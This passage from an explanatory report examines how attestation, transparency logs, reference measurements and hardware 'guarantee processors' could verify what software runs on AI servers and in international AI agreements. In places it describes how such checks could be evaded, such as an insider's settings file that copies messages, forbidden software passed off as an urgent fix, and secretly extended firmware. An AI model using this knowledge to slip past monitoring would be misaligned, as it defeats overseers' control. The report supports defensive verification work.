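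Cloudflare's log is a numbered series of separately signed entries, so it gives weaker protection than a tree of hashes against showing different people different versions of the log. Cloudflare describes an auditing service, built for a different WhatsApp log, that checks whether the numbers are consecutive and the hashes unique. That helps if Meta cheats alone, but if Cloudflare helped, it could give two researchers different hashes for the same entry, and they would discover this only by comparing that entry.

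Hess and colleagues recommended linking each entry to the one before:

new log hash = H(old log hash, new entry)

Linking the log's entries by hash would work like extending a PCR, so two researchers with the same latest hash would know they had the same history. Today they would have to compare every entry, and the revocation lists alone add 2,920 a year if each three-hourly list has its own entry. Meta replied that an attack would need two separate companies to cooperate and that it planned cryptographic checks for a future version. Its white paper still describes a simple log.

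As at Apple, researchers may have to wait to see an image. Meta normally makes the files available as part of a release, but it may hold back an image that includes a still-confidential security fix, typically for up to 90 days. An image that expires after three weeks could then be out of use for almost ten weeks before researchers receive it. They could still discover that it was malicious, but only after it had handled users' messages.

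Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Security and Privacy Assessment*, a separate review for the security firm NCC Group, that users must trust Meta not to put malicious behaviour into the parts that are not open source. They wrote that fully verifiable transparency would require open source code and reproducible builds for everything.

### Common formats and directories

Apple and Meta each built a system for its own service. A hospital with several suppliers would prefer all its reference values in one format, such as the IETF's Concise Reference Integrity Manifest (CoRIM), which was still a draft in 2026.

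NVIDIA already uses CoRIM for some of its networking hardware. NVIDIA's *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* lists three generations of ConnectX network cards and the BlueField-3 processor. The CoRIM files follow draft 06 of the standard, and NVIDIA warns that they may change when the IETF completes it.

In April 2025, the ConnectX-7 network card was the only product in NVIDIA's directory of RIM files that used CoRIM, and the GPU files used an older format. The IETF wiki also shows that a shared format does not guarantee compatible contents. The ConnectX-7 file named NVIDIA as the maker but left out the field that identifies the product, so software with files for several products could not use that field to find the right values. The certificate for the signing key is valid until the end of 2039, so a thief could misuse the key for years if NVIDIA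 did not revoke the certificate or its customers did not check for revocation.

A signed file in the directory shows that NVIDIA vouches for a value, but not that other customers receive the same file. Hess and colleagues therefore suggested that Meta consider a transparency log for NVIDIA's reference values and certificates.

A directory also needs a clear rule about who publishes which hash. In *Can Attestation Follow in the Footsteps of TLS?*, Scott gives the example of an organisation that runs Nextcloud, a file-sharing program, on Amazon's cloud. Nextcloud's developers could publish the expected hash, but an integrator who adds plug-ins produces a different image, and the organisation may build its own. Scott suggests the organisation's internet domain record could point to the developers' list of valid releases. The organisation would not have to change the record at every upgrade,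 but would have to accept the developers' judgement.

### The cost of examining each release

Hess and colleagues found one flaw in Meta's VMs that neither a log nor a reproducible build would have revealed. The VMs loaded a settings file after the processor had measured the image. An insider could have added a setting that makes Linux load an extra library into a program, and that library could have copied users' messages. The image's hash would still have matched the log. The reviewers found the flaw by studying how the software used the file. Meta now allows only a fixed set of settings with restricted values.

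This kind of examination can justify approving an image, but it takes a lot of work. Six consultants from Trail of Bits spent 12 engineer-weeks on the service, plus five engineer-days checking the fixes. They found 28 problems, eight of them severe. Meta fully fixed 16 and partly fixed four before launch. NCC Group's review took another 115 person-days and produced 21 findings. Together, the two reviews took about 180 person-days.

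Even with this effort, Trail of Bits did not examine AMD's or NVIDIA's firmware and drivers, and NCC Group left out the service's many software dependencies. NCC Group also reported that the host could attach unnecessary network connections to a VM, through which data might leak. Trail of Bits does not list this among its 28 findings, so a single review would not have found every serious flaw.

The software also keeps changing. Trail of Bits finished its main review on 28 February 2025 and delivered the final report on 26 August. At one base image a week, about 25 newer images would have appeared in between. Reviewers don't have to start again each time if they can see what changed, but the yearly cost still rises with the number of releases:

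yearly review time = releases a year × days to review one release

The table shows the working days needed after the first full review. The two review times are assumptions. The three release rates are monthly (an operator's images), weekly (Meta's base images), and every working day (builds deployed by the AI company in the earlier example).

| Releases a year | One day per release | Five days per release |
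|---:|---:|---:|
| 12 | 12 | 60 |
| 52 | 52 | 260 |
| 250 | 250 | 1,250 |

The largest figure is equivalent to almost six reviewers working full time, at 220 working days a year. Many customers could share the cost of employing reviewers if they accepted the same ones.

Reproducible and attested builds can make each review shorter. If a patch changes 40 lines of vLLM, a reviewer can read those lines, and the build evidence shows that the image contains them. Without that evidence, the reviewer has to compare two sets of machine code. cuBLAS has no public source, so most reviewers of a new version would probably have to accept NVIDIA's description of the change.

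Separating the base image from the application also helps because, as Hess and colleagues noted, reviewers would not have to analyse one again when only the other changed. But services gain new functions that need review. The contents list of Apple's PCC guide, as recorded by ConductAtlas, includes image generation, speech synthesis and a separate component for decoding media.

Urgent fixes leave little time for any of this, and waiting for a review means running software with a known flaw, as it did with certified kernels. Hess and colleagues recommended that an independent reviewer under contract examine the changes to any image Meta can't publish promptly and publicly state the result. The hospital could require a signed statement like this for every release and have its software check the signature automatically. The company would then need a reviewer on call for urgent releases.

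## What changes when the verifier is a rival company or a foreign state?

A hospital that distrusts a company's new image can hire a reviewer or choose another supplier. Two rival AI companies have fewer options, as do two governments that have agreed to limit AI development. Each may suspect the other's reviewers, hardware suppliers and reasons for releasing an update. This matters more the longer the attestation has to last, which may be an afternoon for a test of a rival's model or years for an agreement that covers many data centres.

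### One evaluation, one image

In an outside evaluation, both sides have secrets to protect. If the evaluator sends its test questions to the AI company, the company could train its next model on them, deliberately or by accident. If the company hands over its model weights, it risks losing its most valuable asset. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that evaluations have to protect both sides and that current methods protect evaluators poorly. A confidential VM addresses this by letting each side check which software it has loaded before sending it any secrets.

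*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a 2024 trial of this. OpenMined, a non-profit that writes privacy software, ran the trial with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. No real secrets were at risk, because GPT-2, an openly available model, stood in for Anthropic's model, and the test data was five rows of a public biology dataset. Both sides reviewed and signed all the code, and the VM shut down after delivering the result. Agreeing on the computation and running it took 28 minutes with everyone on one call, including 71 seconds of computer time.

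*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced a later pilot on 27 August, in which Google DeepMind used a proprietary model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Singapore's AI Safety Institute and AVERI, a research institute for AI auditing, tested the model, and AVERI used questions that no model had ever processed. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. One party starts the VM and can switch it off, but has no other privilege. Each party then requests a signed report, compares the measurements with the values it expects, and uploads its code and data. The VM runs the code only after both parties have approved it.

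The approved list for such a test needs one image, plus one firmware version for each chip. If NVIDIA releases a new driver the next morning, nobody has to add it to the list or withdraw the old one, because the VM no longer exists.

Even a single image was hard to inspect. Trask and colleagues had planned to let each side black out the secret parts of its code. A tool would confirm that the hidden parts called only approved functions from open libraries, none of which could send data out of the VM. To use this method, Google would have had to run Gemini without its proprietary functions, which the team judged too large an engineering task. AVERI therefore accepted some code it could not inspect. Outsiders also could not reproduce the operating system's builds, because the build process uses private signing keys.

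Google's services also signed and verified the attestation report. Trask and colleagues explain that a confidential VM protects its users as long as the cloud provider and the chip maker do not conspire against them. In this pilot, the cloud provider also owned the model. AVERI knew about the limits on inspection and accepted the arrangement, but a direct competitor of Google might not have.

The result of such a test applies only to the model that ran in the VM. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests hashing the model's code and weights during the evaluation and again in deployment, then comparing the two. The hashes will stop matching as soon as the company makes its inference code slightly faster. The parties then need a rule for which changes to accept, and they have to monitor the model continuously instead of evaluating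 it once.

### Thirty days to review, fourteen between releases

Suppose two states agree that large data centres may run only software that both have reviewed, so that neither can hide a forbidden training run. A new release appears every 14 days, close to the rate assumed for the hospital's inference server. Each review starts on the day of release and takes 30 days.

| Day | Event | Newest release | Newest approved | Releases behind |
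|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 30 | Review of release 1 ends | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 42 | Release 4 appears | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 44 | Review of release 2 ends | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 56 | Release 5 appears | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 58 | Review of release 3 ends | 5 | 3 | 2 |

The newest approved version is always at least two releases behind, and for two days in every fourteen it is three behind. Hiring more reviewers does not help unless they finish each review sooner. To catch up completely, they would have to finish each one in less than 14 days.

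The table also assumes enough staff for two or three simultaneous reviews. A single team can review only about 12 of the 26 releases each year. If it always starts on the newest release, the approved version will be 60 to 74 days old by the time the team approves the next one. An agreement may also cover several companies, each with its own software. Eight companies that each release an image every fortnight would produce 208 images a year, with about 17 under review at any time.

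The delay is dangerous when a release fixes a security flaw. Suppose release 4 repairs a serious flaw in all the earlier versions. Reviewers will not approve it until day 72, so for 30 days the operator must run an approved version with a known flaw, run the repaired version without a review, or shut the data centre down. NVIDIA's April 2026 driver fixes came out 20 days before NVIDIA announced the flaws, so a 30-day review would have ended ten days after the announcement.

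Within one company, the obvious way to handle an urgent fix is to install it at once and review it later. Between rivals, this would let a cheat label forbidden software an urgent fix and run it for 30 days. Reviewing first is also risky, because foreign reviewers can work out the flaw from the fix, and their government could attack the other side's data centres while those are still running the vulnerable version.

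### Why one company's remedies may not work

An operator that checks its own GPUs can take the reference values from the manifests in NVIDIA's RIM service. A foreign government may not want to, because it would have to trust NVIDIA not to publish values for tampered firmware under pressure from the US government. NVIDIA could also revoke a manifest's certificate and make compliant GPUs fail attestation. A government could keep its own copies of the manifests to detect later changes, but it still would not know what the firmware does.

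Other uses of attestation also depend on the vendor. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) notes that the strength of the evidence depends partly on how fresh the reference manifest is and on trust in the vendor's attestation infrastructure. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes running AI safety benchmarks in protected hardware and acknowledges that this approach still depends on hardware providers.

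Trask and colleagues accept that nobody outside AMD or Intel can rebuild the processor's lowest-level firmware. They are somewhat reassured because every customer gets the same firmware, so a cloud operator cannot alter it to target one victim. This argument works well against a dishonest cloud operator but less well against a state that might persuade a manufacturer to put the same weakness in every chip.

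States that distrust the hardware vendor could choose their own verifier to approve the firmware. That verifier would need access to the firmware's source code or design, because otherwise it would be signing a hash of firmware it understood no better than other outsiders do.

AI companies have strong reasons to refuse such access to their own code. They may even refuse to provide a detailed event log, which would help an attacker just as a list of a PC's software would. A rival could also count the hashes of private components and see how often each one changes. A burst of new model hashes might reveal that a company had started training models for a new purpose. Using one hash for the whole image would hide these details from rivals, but it would also hide them from the reviewers.

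### Attesting only a small monitor

In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) propose leaving most of the AI software off the approved list. Each AI chip would have a small "guarantee processor" beside it, inside an enclosure that reveals or responds to tampering. This processor would observe the chip's work, check it against the agreed rules and sign a certificate if the work complied. The model and its data would stay on the device.

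Petrie and Aarne give several reasons for using a separate processor. It can be smaller and simpler than an AI accelerator, and it doesn't have to be as fast. Its designers could publish everything without exposing a trade secret, and inspectors could compare randomly chosen chips with the published design. If its firmware changed four times a year, the two states would have four releases to review instead of 26. The data centre could update PyTorch every day without asking for approval.

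However, the processor has to check the work using measurements that unapproved software can't falsify. It could read the accelerator's memory, watch network traffic or measure power use. It could also record the instructions sent to the accelerator, but this helps only if the accelerator carries them out faithfully. In the design that Petrie and Aarne consider more robust, all data entering or leaving the accelerator passes through the guarantee processor. Someone would still have to write software that can recognise a forbidden training run from this data.

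The hardware would also take time to deploy. Petrie and Aarne estimate that guarantee processors built into new accelerators would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older hardware in frontier AI development, counting from when the manufacturer starts work. Adding a separate device to existing machines would be quicker, and installing new firmware on processors already inside the GPU would be quicker still. But those processors typically accept only firmware that their manufacturer has signed, so the states would again depend on the vendor.

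Software in confidential VMs could fill the gap in the meantime by signing a record of the programs and data used in a training run, which auditors could then check. But it can't stop a developer from doing other work outside the VM. Petrie and Aarne also think it would probably not withstand a sophisticated attacker with unrestricted physical access, which a government has if it owns the data centre.

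If states cannot agree on one processor, a device could use two. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a design in which each bloc makes its own processor to the same specification and the device locks if their outputs differ, so neither bloc has to trust the other's processor. Both still have to trust the enclosure around the mechanism that compares the outputs, which might mean nesting several enclosures made by different blocs. Updates would need careful timing, because processors running different versions of the rules could produce different outputs for legitimate work.

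### Freezing versions and making them expire

The states could also approve software once a quarter and allow no changes in between. If a 30-day review preceded each 90-day period, the software would be 30 days old at the start of the period and 120 days old at the end, when it would be eight releases behind. This freeze would reduce reviewers' work but leave known flaws in place for longer, and the states would still need a procedure for emergencies.

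Aarne and Petrie propose a similar timetable for the guarantee processor's firmware. A set of approvers, probably major states or blocs, would all have to sign each update. Each update would expire after a fixed time, such as three months, and a device without a newer one would lock down or fall back to restrictive basic rules. They want updates to expire mainly so that everyone has to install new rules. Otherwise, a state could put off installing an update until its rivals had installed it, and would then be the only one still able to do what the new rules forbid.

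They suggest that the earliest versions might last only a month, so that bugs could be fixed quickly. A 30-day review would take that whole month. Reviewers would have to start on the next version the day the current one took effect, so the next version could not include a fix for any bug found after that day.

Expiry dates also let each approver threaten the others. An approver that had secretly defeated the monitor on its own chips could lock everyone else's by refusing to sign the next update. Aarne and Petrie would therefore let a smaller group, such as a majority of approvers, extend the life of the current version. But if the approvers want to replace that version because of a security flaw, extending it keeps the flawed version in use.

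If one signature were enough for an extension, a state could publicly agree to stricter rules and secretly extend approval of the old firmware for some of its data centres. Requiring a majority of approvers to sign makes this harder. With only three approvers, though, two could withhold an extension to extract concessions from the third. Another remedy is to keep each approver's signing key in a device that numbers everything it signs, which would prevent an approver from secretly authorising two versions for the same period. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to future research.

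### Joint review

Aarne and Petrie prefer unanimous approval because it stops one group of states from using updates against another. Under majority voting, for example, a coalition could approve an update that slows down a type of chip used mainly by a single rival. But under unanimity, a new restriction can pass only if the most risk-tolerant approver accepts it, and decisions take longer as the number of approvers grows.

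A neutral certifier could do the technical work, but each state would have to trust that it had found any hidden weakness. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. They recommend that the designers justify every choice in detail to reviewers from all sides. States that are suspicious enough might insist on designing the device together from the start.

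Reproducible builds would let each state calculate the firmware's expected measurement for itself. Trask and colleagues point out that a single honest rebuilder can expose a substitution by publishing a mismatch, so no state has to accept another's verdict. The states could still disagree about whether the source code is harmless. Reproducible builds suit a small open monitor much better than a full AI stack with closed libraries such as cuBLAS.

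For secret code, Scher and Thiergart discuss using a data centre that both sides trust not to leak. A verifier could rerun part of a declared workload there and compare the results. They also consider having an AI system review the code and report only whether it complies. Both states would have to approve that system, and it would presumably need updates too.

### Signals that do not depend on software hashes

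A limit on the connections between chips can restrict what a data centre does, whatever software it runs. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to one another but a very slow link to the outside. The slow link can carry text in and out, so the chips can still answer users' questions, but it can't carry the much larger volume of data that several groups of chips exchange when they train a model together. Inspectors would have to check the cables and equipment but would not need to see any code.

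Other methods use timing. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) send a GPU a calculation that it can finish on time only if enough of its capacity is free. In one version, the GPU has to try many inputs to find one whose hash falls below a chosen number, while the verifier can check the answer with a single hash. A late answer suggests that the GPU is busy with something else, though that could be permitted work. The method needs no trusted firmware, but the calculations use extra power, and Monfared and colleagues describe the measurements as heuristic indicators, not proofs.

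In *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, Alpay and Alpay (2026) measured how long each part of a GPU takes to reach different regions of its memory. The pattern stayed almost constant during six hours at full load and distinguished two chips of different models without error. They did not test two chips of the same model and rely on earlier research for that case. They also used network delays to place one rented B200 GPU within 44 kilometres of its claimed location.

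An inspector could use such fingerprints to check that nobody has swapped or moved a chip. This would require a reference fingerprint for every GPU in a data centre, which could mean 100,000 of them. Unlike software hashes, the fingerprints should not need replacing every fortnight. But they do not show what the chip is running or whether its firmware is intact, and the machine's owner can refuse to run the test.

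Power use is harder to fake than a software record, and Petrie and Aarne see it as a useful cross-check. Scher and Thiergart doubt that inspectors could classify workloads from power use alone if a state were trying to deceive them. These signals are therefore better suited to catching a false declaration than to replacing attestation. For example, inspectors could investigate a data centre that declared its GPUs idle but kept answering the puzzles late.

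### Who would approve the updates?

The governance literature offers little on this question. Aarne and Petrie give the most detailed procedure, with signatures, expiry dates and extensions, but it covers the firmware of a monitor that does not yet exist at scale, not the drivers, CUDA libraries and ML frameworks that data centres run today. Scher and Thiergart explain how two parties could approve code for an evaluation, and warn that specifying the approved code becomes complex if evaluators want to retrain the model or examine its internals. In their discussion of evaluations, they do not say who would approve the next version.

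The pilots largely avoided the question by shutting down the VM. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* mentions work on the practical problem of organisations that update their software at different times but still want to work together, but it does not describe a solution. Trask and colleagues identify legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck, ahead of computing costs. Continuous monitoring would require repeating at least the code review with every release.

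Much of the literature is still about whether attestation is available at all. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that workload attestation on AI accelerators needs further research and development before governments could rely on it. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the four AI vendors it surveyed offered NVIDIA's confidential computing through an API, the interface that customers' programs use to access a model. An outside verifier would therefore have no attestation report from those services to compare with a list of approved hashes.

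As of October 2026, no public agreement between states appears to specify attested software, and no official audit scheme appears to set rules for updating it. Standards may come first, because NIST, the US standards agency, is researching secure evaluations with OpenMined and intends the work to inform voluntary standards.
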